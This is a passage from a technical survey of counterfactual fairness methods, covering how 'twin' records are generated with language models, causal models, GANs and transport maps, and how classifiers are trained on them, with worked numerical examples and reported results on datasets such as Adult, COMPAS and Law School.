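Language models offer another way to generate twins, since they have learned a lot about which features depend on which. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) uses one to generate synthetic health data under causal fairness constraints. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, come closer to making twins. They gave a language model one record at a time, from COMPAS or from a dataset on urinary tract infections in young children, and asked what the record would look like if the person's race were different. They instructed the model to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. This instruction is delicate because the model learned what depends on race from text that contains many stereotypes.

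Anderson and colleagues then checked the edits against causal links that an algorithm had estimated from the data. They discarded the edits that broke at least one link, which were 23 percent of the COMPAS edits and 32 percent of the medical ones. Some of the discarded edits may have been reasonable, because the algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. A stronger language model might do better. They used a small one, with 8 billion parameters, so they could run it on their own computer and keep the health records private.

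Anderson and colleagues used the pairs to adjust a classifier's internal activations without retraining it, and did the same with flip twins for comparison. Adjustments based on the language model's twins reduced the twin gap in all four tests, by 0.02 to 0.09, and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Adjustments based on flip twins reduced the gap by 0.09 to 0.15 in three tests, while lowering accuracy by up to 5.5 points, and increased the gap by 0.17 in the fourth. The researchers suggest that flips may produce unrealistic records, so that part of the adjustment corrects for oddities unrelated to race. They caution that the two sets of twins also differed in size and filtering.

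## Generating twins from a causal model

Autoencoders learn how groups differ, but not which differences the protected attribute causes. A structural causal model supplies this information, with an equation for each feature. Arrows drawn from causes to their effects form a graph without loops, so we can compute each feature after its causes.

### Infer, set, recompute

Producing an adjusted twin takes three steps, which researchers in causal inference call abduction, action and prediction. Zuo and colleagues illustrate them with a model of law students. With race as the only protected attribute, it has two equations for the features:

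$$T = b_T + w_T R + U_T, \qquad G = b_G + w_G R + U_G$$

Here $T$ is the admission test score, $G$ is the college grade average, and $R$ is 1 for a non-white student and 0 for a white one. The unobserved factors $U_T$ and $U_G$ stand for everything else that affects $T$ and $G$. In Álvarez and Ruggieri's law school experiment, the fitted effects of race were $w_T = -4.64$ and $w_G = -0.22$. Suppose that $b_T = 38$ and $b_G = 3.3$, which are invented values, and that a non-white student has a test score of 35 and a grade average of 3.0.

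First, we infer the unobserved factors by solving the equations for them:

$$U_T = 35 - 38 + 4.64 = 1.64, \qquad U_G = 3.0 - 3.3 + 0.22 = -0.08$$

The student did 1.64 points better on the test than the model predicts for a non-white student, and slightly worse in college. Second, we set $R$ to 0. Third, we recompute both results with the same unobserved factors:

$$T' = 38 + 1.64 = 39.64, \qquad G' = 3.3 - 0.08 = 3.22$$

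The constants $b_T$ and $b_G$ cancel out, so the twin is the original plus the effect of race. Every non-white student's twin scores 4.64 points higher than the student, so a student close to full marks gets a twin with a score above the maximum.

Other equations can be harder to solve. If several values of the unobserved factors could have produced the same record, as usually happens with a categorical feature such as occupation, the first step yields a probability distribution over these values instead of a single value. We then draw values from this distribution, so one record can have many adjusted twins.

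### Same records, different twins

Data alone cannot tell us which equations are right. Suppose that marriage happens at random, that the weekly hours of unmarried men follow a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 4, and that those of married men have mean 44 and the same standard deviation. Let $A$ be 1 for married men and 0 for the others, and let $U$ be a standard normal factor. One model that fits is

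$$H = 40 + 4A + 4U$$

Another model uses $H = 40 + 4U$ for unmarried men and $H = 44 - 4U$ for married men. Since $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution, both models produce the same distribution of hours within each group. When a man's marital status changes, the first model keeps his rank and the second reverses it, so a man at the 90th percentile of hours in one group moves to the 10th percentile in the other.

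| Married man's hours | His rank among married men | Unmarried twin's hours, same-rank model | Unmarried twin's hours, mirror model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2nd percentile | 32 | 48 |
| 44 | 50th percentile | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 60th percentile | 41 | 39 |
| 52 | 98th percentile | 48 | 32 |

The mirror model is possible, though it sounds odd. Perhaps the men who work longest when married do so to support a family and would work the shortest hours if single. Neither more records nor an experiment that assigned marriage by lottery would settle the matter, because we would still see each man's hours under only one marital status.

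*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which these two twins are the only candidates. It divides the features into covariates, which the protected attribute does not affect, and mediators, through which the attribute affects the outcome. In the example of the married manager, age is a covariate and weekly hours are a mediator.

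The proof needs three substantial assumptions. First, no hidden factor may influence both the attribute and the mediator among people with the same covariates. This would fail if ambition made men more likely both to marry and to work long hours. Second, every value of the attribute must occur at every combination of covariates. If the data contained no married 17-year-olds, we could not identify the married twin of a single 17-year-old. Third, there must be a single continuous mediator that depends on one unobserved factor through a smooth function that only rises or only falls within each group.

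Let $F_{x,a}(m)$ be the share of people with covariates $x$ and attribute $a$ whose mediator is at most $m$. Under these assumptions, the twin's mediator is one of

$$m' = F_{x,a'}^{-1}\big(F_{x,a}(m)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad m' = F_{x,a'}^{-1}\big(1 - F_{x,a}(m)\big)$$

The twin has either the same rank in the other group or the mirrored rank. To choose between them, we have to assume the unobserved factor works in the same direction in both groups. This is plausible for ability and test scores, but no data can confirm it.

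The requirement of a single continuous mediator is the most restrictive condition in practice. Most columns in Adult are categorical, and some, such as occupation, have no natural order and therefore no ranks to preserve. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues acknowledge that several continuous mediators give a continuum of solutions instead of two.

### What a wrong graph does

So far, the arrows in the graph have been correct. In the CLAIRE paper, Ma and colleagues calculate what happens when they are not. Their example has a protected attribute $S$ (race), education $X_1$, salary $Y$, which the model should predict, and the kind of car a person buys, $X_2$:

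$$X_1 = S + U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. Changing $S$ from 0 to 1 raises education by 1, which raises salary by 1, which raises the car variable by 1. For a linear predictor $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2 + w_S S$, the true twin gap is therefore $|w_1 + w_2 + w_S|$.

Suppose someone reverses an arrow and assumes that the car influences the salary. The twin then has a different education but the same car, and the gap appears to be $|w_1 + w_S|$. With weights of 0.5 on education, 0.5 on the car and −0.5 on race, the apparent gap is zero, although the true gap is 0.5. Training on these twins would not reduce the weight on the car. A method that predicts only from features that race does not influence would do no better, because it would accept the car as an input.

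In their other example, people with $S = 1$ make up a tenth of the data, and the fitted model omits the effect of race on education. In this model, race affects nothing, so the adjusted twin is identical to a flip twin. The apparent gap is $|w_S|$, and deleting the race column reduces it to zero. But a predictor that simply uses education still has a true gap of 1. With a thousand records, an effect this large would be hard to miss even in a group of a hundred, so this error is more likely with weaker effects and smaller groups.

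These calculations use invented equations, so they do not show how often real graphs contain such errors. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues suggest treating every doubtful feature as a mediator, which would have avoided both mistakes. The drawback is that features merely correlated with the attribute, such as age with marriage, would then change in the twin for no good reason.

The choice of causal model matters even when the columns are sorted in the same way. Zuo and colleagues fitted two causal models to Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. One has a single set of unobserved factors behind all the features, while the other has separate factors for the features that sex influences and those it doesn't. They trained a logistic regression only on information that sex does not influence, and it reached 76.0 percent accuracy under the first model and 78.6 percent under the second. The records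 and the fairness rule were the same, but the models differed in how much information about a person they treated as independent of sex.

### Neural networks in place of equations

Linear equations describe most tables poorly, so researchers have replaced them with neural networks. These can fit complicated relationships, but they cannot by themselves remove the ambiguity about ranks.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues call their system the Generative Counterfactual Fairness Network (GCFN). It uses a GAN and skips the inference of unobserved factors. The generator $G$ receives a person's covariates $X$, protected attribute $A$ and mediators $M$, and outputs two versions of the mediators, one for each value of the attribute. For the married manager, it might output 45 hours if married and 41 if unmarried. The discriminator $D$ then sees his covariates, his real hours and the generated hours for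 the other marital status, and has to work out which hours are real. This amounts to guessing whether he is married. The two networks solve

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(X, \tilde{M})_A\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M - G(X,A,M)_A \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the pair of real and generated mediators, and $D(X,\tilde{M})_A$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct answer. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, makes the generator reproduce the real hours for the person's actual status. The generator succeeds when pairs built from married men look just like pairs built from unmarried men of the same age.

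The generator is deterministic, so each trained network gives a record exactly one twin. The starting point and course of training determine whether it is the same-rank or the mirrored twin. The researchers therefore train ten GANs and penalise the classifier for its largest twin gap across the ten. This is sensible, but all ten might arrive at the same solution, and with several mediators there is a continuum of solutions, which ten networks cannot cover.

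The fairness guarantee is a bound on the true twin gap. If $h$ is the classifier, $m'$ is the true twin's mediator and $\hat{m}'$ is the generated one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x,m) - h(x,m'))^2\big] \le 2C^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(m' - \hat{m}')^2\big] + 2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x,m) - h(x,\hat{m}'))^2\big]$$

The constant $C$ limits how steeply the classifier's score can change. (The published bound omits the factors of 2 and the square on $C$ that squared distances require, but the conclusion is the same.) We can measure the last term and train the classifier to reduce it, but we cannot measure the twins' error on real data. A small measured gap therefore implies a small true gap only if the assumptions behind the twins hold. These assumptions do not all hold on Adult, where GCFN's mediators are marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer.

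On simulated data, the equations give the true twins, so the error can be measured. On three simulated datasets, the normalised squared error of GCFN's twins was 0.14, 0.05 and 0.08. A flip twin, which leaves the mediators unchanged, would score 1. This is good evidence that the generator does more than copy its input. But the unobserved factors in these simulations had a variance of only 0.01, so people with the same covariates and attribute had very similar mediators. The same-rank and mirrored twins therefore nearly coincided, whereas in the working-hours example they differ by 6.4 hours on average. This made the tests easy in the most important respect, because a generator could score well by producing either kind of twin.

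GCFN's results on COMPAS are harder to interpret. The researchers compared its predictions with the official risk score. With GCFN, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell from 42.0 to 35.2 percent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 67.5 percent, but the false negative rate rose from 26.9 to 30.3 percent. A model that simply labels fewer people high-risk would also produce fewer false positives and more false negatives. The official score is also a different kind of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the twins.

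Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, still infer the unobserved factors. A neural causal model is a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose unobserved factors are random noise. One network generates a person's features from the protected attribute and the noise. A second network takes a record and produces noise values that could have generated it. To make a twin, we get noise values for the record from the second network, then feed them to the first network with the protected attribute changed.

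Four terms guide the training:

- The generated features must have the same distribution as the real ones for each value of the attribute.
- The inferred factors must fit together with the records and attributes in the way the generating network implies.
- If we set everyone's attribute to the same value, the resulting twins must, as a group, resemble the real people who have that value. This catches errors that arise when the second network infers the factors badly.
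- An optional term keeps each twin close to its original.

The third term cannot resolve the ambiguity about working hours, because if we make every man unmarried, both models give a normal distribution with mean 40, the same as for real unmarried men. Only the optional term can distinguish the two models. The same-rank twin is always 4 hours away from the original and the mirrored twin is 7.2 hours away on average, so training would favour the same-rank twin. Kher and colleagues openly adopt this preference for small changes because the data do not settle the question. If the term's weight is too high, the generator will change too little and produce nearly a flip twin.

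The experiments leave the generator largely untested. Kher and colleagues used simulated insurance data with 5,000 records and a real crime dataset with 1,794 training records, and reported a better balance between accuracy and fairness than with a rival penalty. But they used their own twins on both sides of the comparison and varied only the fairness penalty, so the better result is evidence for their penalty but little evidence about the twins. The tests also included only continuous attributes.

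Tian and colleagues change the graph itself. Their system, EXOC, drops the assumption, which CLAIRE makes, that nothing causes the protected attribute. It adds a hidden variable $S'$ that influences both the attribute and the outcome, replacing the direct arrow between them. They give the example of geography, from which one can partly infer race. A second hidden variable, $S''$, depends on the outcome, and training minimises

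$$L = L_{\text{ELBO}} + \gamma\, R\big(\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert S' - S'' \rVert^2\big)$$

The first term fits the hidden variables to the data, much as in a VAE. The function $R$ rescales the second term to a similar size, and the user sets that term's weight $\gamma$ to favour accuracy or fairness. EXOC completes only the first of the three steps. It infers hidden variables, including one for knowledge, and trains a simple regression on the knowledge variable. Training therefore needs no twins, and Tian and colleagues generate them only to measure fairness.

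With race as the protected attribute, EXOC was 74.8 percent accurate on Adult, compared with 72.7 percent for a predictor based on the causal model of Kusner and colleagues. Its unfairness, measured by MMD, was 3.9 against 4.4. On Law School the two were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.902 and 0.904, and the difference in unfairness (4.7 against 5.3) was about as large as the variation between runs. On a synthetic version of Adult, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 lowered unfairness from 3.5 to 1.8 and accuracy from 76.5 to 74.6 percent. A constant prediction would have been 73.7 percent accurate, so the classifier had little predictive value left at $\gamma = 2$.

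The theoretical argument for EXOC is weaker than these results. Its designers removed the direct arrow from race to the outcome, so changing race in the graph cannot affect the outcome directly. If race does have a direct effect, for instance because graders are biased, the graph omits it.

### Which effects to undo

A full adjusted twin undoes every effect of the protected attribute, but some of those effects may be acceptable grounds for a decision. An employer might argue that education should count even if sex influenced it. Path-dependent counterfactual fairness accommodates this view by asking someone to decide which causal paths from the attribute to the outcome are unfair. Features that lie on no unfair path keep their actual values, and only the others change in the twin. If $X_c$ denotes the features that stay fixed, the condition is

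$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a',\, X_c \leftarrow x_c} = y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a,\, X_c \leftarrow x_c} = y \mid x, a\big)$$

We can extend the example of the law student with a test score of 35 and a grade average of 3.0 by assuming that each grade point also adds 4 points to the test score. The total effect of race on the test is still −4.64, of which $4 \times (-0.22) = -0.88$ comes through grades and −3.76 is direct. If a law school regards the path through grades as fair, the twin keeps the grade average of 3.0 and gains only 3.76 points, for a score of 38.76. The fully adjusted twin still has a score of 39.64 and a grade average of 3.22. In this linear model, the arrow from grades to the test changes the twin only when we hold grades fixed.

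Zuo and colleagues measured how much such a choice matters on the Adult dataset. They trained an ordinary logistic regression and calculated its average twin gap when sex changed, first with all the effects of sex included and then with one feature held fixed.

| Effects of sex in the twin | Twin gap, shared unobserved factors | Twin gap, separate unobserved factors |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 0.234 | 0.229 |
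| Type of employer held fixed | 0.234 | 0.229 |
| Education held fixed | 0.188 | 0.207 |

Declaring the type of employer fair did not change the gap. Declaring education fair reduced it by 19 percent under one causal model and 10 percent under the other, without any change to the classifier. Someone can therefore improve a fairness score somewhat by choosing which causal paths to declare fair, and the size of the improvement depends on a causal model that the data cannot confirm.

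*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) applies a selective approach to vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different columns about the same people and train a joint classifier without sharing the raw data. A bank might have account histories, while an employer has income records. No participant sees a whole record, so nobody can easily write down a causal graph for all of it.

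Their method, SCC-VFL, sorts the features into three roles: features that the protected attribute does not affect, mediators that a policy permits, and proxies that it forbids. To help with this, a server distributes a deliberately noisy summary of the protected attribute, and each organisation tests whether the summary improves its predictions of a feature from its other features. In the experiments, the 60 percent of features with the strongest link counted as affected by the attribute, and half of those counted as proxies. These shares were fixed in advance, regardless of how strong the links were. Wasif and colleagues describe the procedure as a screening aid for people who set the policy, not as a way to discover causes.

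A generator at each organisation then edits the permitted mediators, and training penalises the classifier if its prediction changes. This is nearly the reverse of path-dependent fairness, which holds acceptable features fixed and changes the others. SCC-VFL leaves the forbidden proxies unchanged, so a classifier that relies on them can pass the test, as with flip twins. An adversary is supposed to limit what the proxies reveal. But on German credit data, a separate attacker could still infer the protected attribute from the model's internal representations with 57.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 62 percent under the rival methods.

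On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, only 0.09 percent of decisions reportedly flipped between record and twin, compared with 0.68 percent for the best competing method. When the data differed systematically between participants, the rates were 0.12 and 6.24 percent. In a separate test, removing the generator raised the flip rate from 0.11 to 0.94 percent, so the edited mediators contribute to stability. But accuracy was only 72.2 percent. A classifier that approved everyone would never flip and would be right 70 percent of the time, because seven in ten people in this dataset are good credit risks.

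### Mapping one group onto the other

Without a causal graph, a cruder option is to learn a map that turns one group's records into records that look like the other's. Yao and Liu (2023) do this in *On the Cause of Unfairness* to find out how individual training records contribute to a model's unfairness. Their map approximates optimal transport, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement.

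They train a GAN on the two groups. The generator $G$ receives a record $x$ from the first group and minimises

$$L_G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \big[\, D(G(x)) + \lambda\, \lVert x - G(x) \rVert \,\big]$$

The discriminator's score $D$ is lower for records that look like real members of the second group. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises the distance between a record and its twin. Without it, the generator could match the second group perfectly while pairing people at random. If $\lambda$ were too large, the generator would hardly change the records.

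For a single continuous feature, preserving everyone's rank minimizes total movement. In the working-hours example, the map therefore sends a married man who works 45 hours to an unmarried twin who works 41, as the same-rank causal model does. The two methods agree there because marriage was random and the unobserved factor affected hours in the same direction in both groups.

Outside that case, the map treats every difference between the groups as an effect of the protected attribute, so many married people get twins who are too young, as they do with some autoencoders. The pairing also depends on how distance is measured. If income is in dollars and age in years, a change of 100 dollars counts as a greater distance than a change of 50 years, so the map will preserve incomes even if that means changing ages more. Rescaling the columns changes who is whose twin without adding any causal information.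 Yao and Liu call their approach a heuristic and say that it does not belong to causal inference.

Even partial causal knowledge can improve the map. If we know that marriage doesn't change age, we can map married people only onto unmarried people of the same age. GCFN does essentially this by giving the covariates to both of its networks. But each additional covariate divides the data into smaller groups, and some ages may have very few married or unmarried people to learn from.

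## Training the classifier on records and twins

We assume for now that each twin has the same label as its original record. Researchers have three main ways to use generated twins in training the classifier. They can add the twins to the training data, train on whichever twin the classifier currently handles worst, or penalise the twin gap directly.

### Adding every twin or choosing the worst

Adding the twins, or mixing, leaves the training procedure unchanged. If $T_i$ is the set of twins of record $i$ that passed the filter, training minimises

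$$\sum_{i} \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{\hat{x} \in T_i} \ell\big(f(\hat{x}), y_i\big) \Big]$$

A record with three twins that pass the filter effectively counts four times in training, while a record with none counts once. People with common combinations of features therefore gain influence on the classifier, because their twins are more likely to pass.

Li and colleagues call their second method AntiDRO. It keeps the worst-case idea of distributionally robust optimisation but restricts the search to realistic twins:

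1. Train the generator, produce a pool of twins and filter it, all before training the classifier.
2. For each record, compute the classifier's current loss on each of its twins and select the twin with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the classifier's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the record plus the loss on the selected twin:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \Big( \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \max_{\hat{x} \in T(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y\big) \Big)\Big]$$

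4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose the married manager, a high earner, scores 0.8, and his never-married, divorced and widowed twins score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The twins' logistic losses are 0.36, 0.69 and 0.51, so AntiDRO trains on the divorced twin, which has the highest loss. Once that twin's score has risen, another twin may have the highest loss. Earlier methods had to search again for a damaging alteration at every step, while AntiDRO only evaluates a short list of twins.

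AntiDRO adds at most one twin's loss per record, however many twins the record has. If every record has just one twin, AntiDRO minimises the same loss as mixing. It selects twins with high loss, and a twin with a large gap can have a low loss. If another of the manager's twins scored 0.98, its gap would be 0.18, larger than the never-married twin's 0.1, but its loss would be tiny.

Li and colleagues relate the method to a limit on how steeply the loss can change. For small changes, the loss on a twin is roughly the loss on the record plus the slope of the loss times the change in each feature. The thresholds limit those changes, so approximately

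$$\max_{\hat{x} \in T(x)} \ell(\hat{x}, y) \;\le\; \ell(x, y) + T_d\, G_d + N_c T_c\, G_c + N_s\, G_s$$

where $G_d$, $G_c$ and $G_s$ are the steepest slopes in any discrete, continuous and protected feature, and $N_c$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of continuous and protected features. (The published bound leaves out $N_c$, which is needed because all the continuous features can change at once.) On Adult, $T_d$ is 1, while six continuous features with a threshold of 0.025 contribute a factor of only 0.15. The pressure therefore falls mostly on marital status and on the one discrete feature that may change, which for a husband is the relationship column. The approximation is rough here, since a change from "husband" to "not in family" is not small.

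In Li and colleagues' experiments, AntiDRO produced smaller gaps than mixing. They attribute this to AntiDRO selecting the worst twin at every step, whereas mixing treats all twins equally. However, AntiDRO requires a custom training loop, so it does not work with a standard logistic regression package.

### Penalising the gap

The third option adds the twin gap to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\, \big(f(x_i) - f(\hat{x}_i)\big)^2 \Big]$$

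The weight $\beta$ lets the user choose how much accuracy to trade for a smaller gap. The penalty does not use the twin's label, so it works even when the correct label is unknown.

CLAIRE, the autoencoder method of Ma and colleagues, applies the penalty one step earlier. A network $\Phi$ first turns the features into a list of ten numbers, called a representation, and a second network predicts the outcome from it. The penalty compares the representation of a record with those of its twins:

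$$L_c = \frac{1}{|S|-1} \sum_{s' \neq s} d\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(\hat{x}_{s'})\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of groups, and $\hat{x}_{s'}$ is the twin with protected attribute $s'$. If the two representations are identical, the predictions are too. But a penalty of zero does not guarantee a twin gap of zero, because Ma and colleagues use the cosine distance for $d$, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The representations (1, 1) and (3, 3) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero, yet a predictor that adds up the entries would output 2 for the first and 6 for the second.

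The full loss also contains a term from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for finding features that predict the outcome in the same way in different settings. Here the settings are the groups. For each group $s$, with prediction error $R_s$, training minimises

$$R_s + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_s(w)}{\partial w} \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

where $R_s(w)$ is the error after multiplying all predictions by $w$. If stretching or shrinking the predictions would improve them for one group, the slope at $w=1$ is not zero, and the classifier pays a penalty. This is meant to discourage reliance on features such as the car in the salary example, whose relationship to the outcome may differ between groups. In a test on synthetic data, this term and the twin penalty each made the predictions fairer.

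Ma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5 and $\lambda$ to 1. When they varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 on Law School, higher values produced fairer predictions but larger errors.

### Mixing as a gap penalty of fixed strength

Mixing also penalises the gap, though its formula does not show this directly. The effect is easiest to see in least squares, where the prediction is $w \cdot x$ and the loss is the squared error. Let a record $x$ have a twin $x + d$, and let $m = x + d/2$ be the midpoint between them. The two errors are $y - w \cdot m + w \cdot d/2$ and $y - w \cdot m - w \cdot d/2$. When we square and add them, the cross terms cancel:

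$$(y - w \cdot x)^2 + \big(y - w \cdot (x+d)\big)^2 = 2\,(y - w \cdot m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot d)^2$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts the label from the midpoint, and the second is half the squared twin gap. Mixing is therefore a gap penalty whose strength the user does not choose. It shrinks the gap but does not generally force it to zero, because leaving some gap can improve the fit at the midpoints.

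The penalty is small when the gap is small. Suppose a man scores 0.66, his female twin scores 0.57, and both have the label 1. The squared errors sum to 0.3005, and the gap contributes 0.004 of that, or 1.3 percent. A proxy that noticeably improves the fit can easily offset that contribution.

With the logistic loss, the identity holds only approximately. The penalty is about $p(1-p)\,g^2/4$, where $g$ is the gap in scores before the model converts them to probabilities, and $p$ is the probability at the midpoint. For the same $g$, the penalty is about five times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.95. Mixing therefore penalizes a given gap most when the probability is near 0.5, which is useful if the cutoff for a favourable decision is also near 0.5.

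### A worked example

A small example shows how the result depends on the kind of twin and on what the model sees. Let $u$ be a student's background factors, with mean 0 and variance 1. The protected attribute $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance and independent of $u$. The student's test score and later grade are

$$x = u + s, \qquad y = u + s$$

Group membership raises both by 1 for one group ($s = 1$) and lowers both by 1 for the other ($s = -1$). The adjusted twin has the same $u$ and the opposite $s$, so its test score is $u - s$. For example, a student with $u = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ scores 1.5, and the twin scores $-0.5$.

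Without twins, the best linear prediction is $x$, which makes no errors and has a twin gap of 2. Flip twins do not help, because they push the weight on $s$ to zero, and it is already zero.

With adjusted twins, the midpoint of the two test scores is $u$, and the difference between them is $-2s$. If the model sees only $x$ and predicts $wx$, the average loss for a record and its twin is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u + s - wu)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w)^2 = 2(1-w)^2 + 2 + 2w^2$$

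The loss is lowest at $w = 1/2$, where the gap is 1. If the model also sees $s$ and predicts $wx + vs$, the loss becomes

$$2(1-w)^2 + 2 + 2(w+v)^2$$

Now $w = 1$ and $v = -1$ are best. The prediction is $x - s$, which equals $u$, and the gap disappears.

| Training data | Model sees | Prediction | Student and adjusted twin | Twin gap | Squared error on real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | $x$ and $s$ | $x$ | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
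| Records and flip twins | $x$ and $s$ | $x$ | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Records and adjusted twins | $x$ | $x/2$ | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Records and adjusted twins | $x$ and $s$ | $x - s$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

For comparison, predicting 0 for everyone would also have no gap, but its squared error would be 2.

With a direct gap penalty at $\beta = 5$, a model that takes both $x$ and $s$ as input has a gap of 0.10 and an error of 0.91. A small gap remains at any finite $\beta$ because using $s$ still lowers the loss on real records. Mixing records and twins removes that advantage, since each value of $u$ then occurs equally often with both values of $s$ and the same label. If the model takes only $x$ as input, the same penalty leaves a gap of 0.18 and raises the error to 1.65, not much better than predicting 0 for everyone.

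### Why keeping the protected attribute can help

A model given only the test score cannot distinguish a student with $u = 0$ and $s = 1$ from one with $u = 2$ and $s = -1$, as both score 1. The first student's twin scores $-1$, and the second student's twin scores 3. To treat each student the same as their twin, the model would have to give the same prediction for scores of $-1$, 1, 3 and so on in steps of 2. A prediction that rises steadily with the test score cannot do this. A model that is also given $s$ can subtract its effect, much as the car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example could correct for race once race was added back to the regression.

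The best way to treat the protected attribute depends on the type of twin. Accurate adjusted twins may work best when the model keeps the attribute and can subtract its effect on the other features. With comparable twins, there is usually no such effect to subtract, because the twin's other features are nearly the same as the original's. Li and colleagues found that adding comparable twins and dropping the protected attribute reduced the gaps on the Adult dataset somewhat more than adding the twins alone.

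Keeping the attribute makes the number of twins important. In the worked example, if there are $c$ adjusted twins for every record, the model that sees $s$ has a gap of

$$\frac{2\,|1-c|}{1+c}$$

With one twin for every two records, the gap is 2/3. With two twins per record, the model overcorrects, and the gap is again 2/3 but favours the group that used to be at a disadvantage. One twin per record is the right number for an attribute with two values, so a filter that discards many twins from one part of the data could upset the balance there.

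The twins also have to be accurate. Suppose the generator undoes only half of the effect of $s$, so that the twin's test score is $u$ instead of $u - s$. Training then gives the prediction $1.2x - 0.6s$. The gap between each record and its generated twin is exactly zero, but the gap between the record and its true twin is 1.2. Dropping the attribute would not solve this problem, because with the same faulty twins, a model given only $x$ would still predict $x$, with a true gap of 2.

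### Whether mixing can be exactly fair

Zuo and colleagues argue that neither augmentation nor a gap penalty can achieve perfect counterfactual fairness, and that no theory guarantees it. There is indeed no general guarantee, but the worked example shows that mixing can sometimes achieve it.

The example extends beyond linear models. Take everyone with the same background factors $u$, and let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the average labels of those in groups 0 and 1. Suppose each record has one accurate adjusted twin. In the enlarged table, the people and twins with background $u$ in group 0 consist of real members of group 0 and twins of members of group 1. The same two sets of labels occur, in the same proportions, among those in group 1. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two groups in the data, the average label is therefore

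$$p_0\, \mu_0 + p_1\, \mu_1$$

in both cases, and a sufficiently flexible model that sees the protected attribute will learn to predict this for both. The argument requires that $u$ be independent of the attribute and that the features and attribute together reveal $u$ exactly. It also needs enough data. A real table rarely meets all these conditions, so in practice mixing usually leaves some gap.

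Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. Under the same assumptions about $u$, training on a mix of real records and twins with copied labels has the same optimum as training on real records alone, if we consider only counterfactually fair predictors.

The experiments of Zuo and colleagues are only weak evidence against this kind of mixing, because they gave each twin a generated label that could change with the protected attribute. In the worked example, a twin's generated label would be $u - s$ instead of $u + s$. The prediction $x$ would then fit every record and twin perfectly, and the gap would stay at 2. This may explain why their augmentation reduced the gap on Adult by only 9 to 27 percent, depending on the version of augmentation and the causal model.

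Their own method guarantees fairness by giving the model the background factors $u$ and a symmetric function of the features of the record and its twin, such as their average. A symmetric function gives the same result when its inputs are swapped, so a person and their twin have the same representation and receive the same prediction whatever the model's weights are. In the worked example, the average of $u + s$ and $u - s$ is $u$, which leads to the same prediction as mixing with $s$ visible.

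The guarantee assumes that the causal model is correct and that the twin's twin is the original record. Zuo and colleagues infer the background factors with an autoencoder, so neither assumption is certain to hold. On Law School, under one of their two causal models, their method left a slightly larger gap (0.108) than an ordinary gap penalty (0.099), which has no such guarantee.

### The least that counterfactual fairness must cost

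Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much predictive performance any counterfactually fair method must give up. Return to the people with the same background factors $u$. An unrestricted model can predict $\mu_0$ for members of group 0 and $\mu_1$ for members of group 1. A fair model has to make a single prediction $q$ for both, which raises the average squared error by

$$p_0\,(\mu_0 - q)^2 + p_1\,(\mu_1 - q)^2$$

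This is smallest when $q = p_0 \mu_0 + p_1 \mu_1$, the prediction that mixing leads to under ideal conditions. The increase is then $p_0 p_1 (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$. Averaging over all background factors gives the minimum cost of fairness:

$$R^*_{\text{fair}} - R^* = p_0\, p_1\, \mathbb{E}_U\big[(\mu_1(U) - \mu_0(U))^2\big]$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest possible error without any restriction and $R^*_{\text{fair}}$ is the lowest possible error under counterfactual fairness. In the worked example, the groups are the same size and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ by 2, so the minimum cost is $\frac{1}{4} \times 2^2 = 1$. Mixing with adjusted twins and the protected attribute has exactly this error, so no fair predictor could do better.

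When one group is small, the added squared error is much larger for its members. If group 1 made up a tenth of the students, the average added squared error would fall to $0.09 \times 4 = 0.36$. But the fair prediction would move by 1.8 for each minority student and by only 0.2 for each majority student, adding squared errors of 3.24 and 0.04 respectively.

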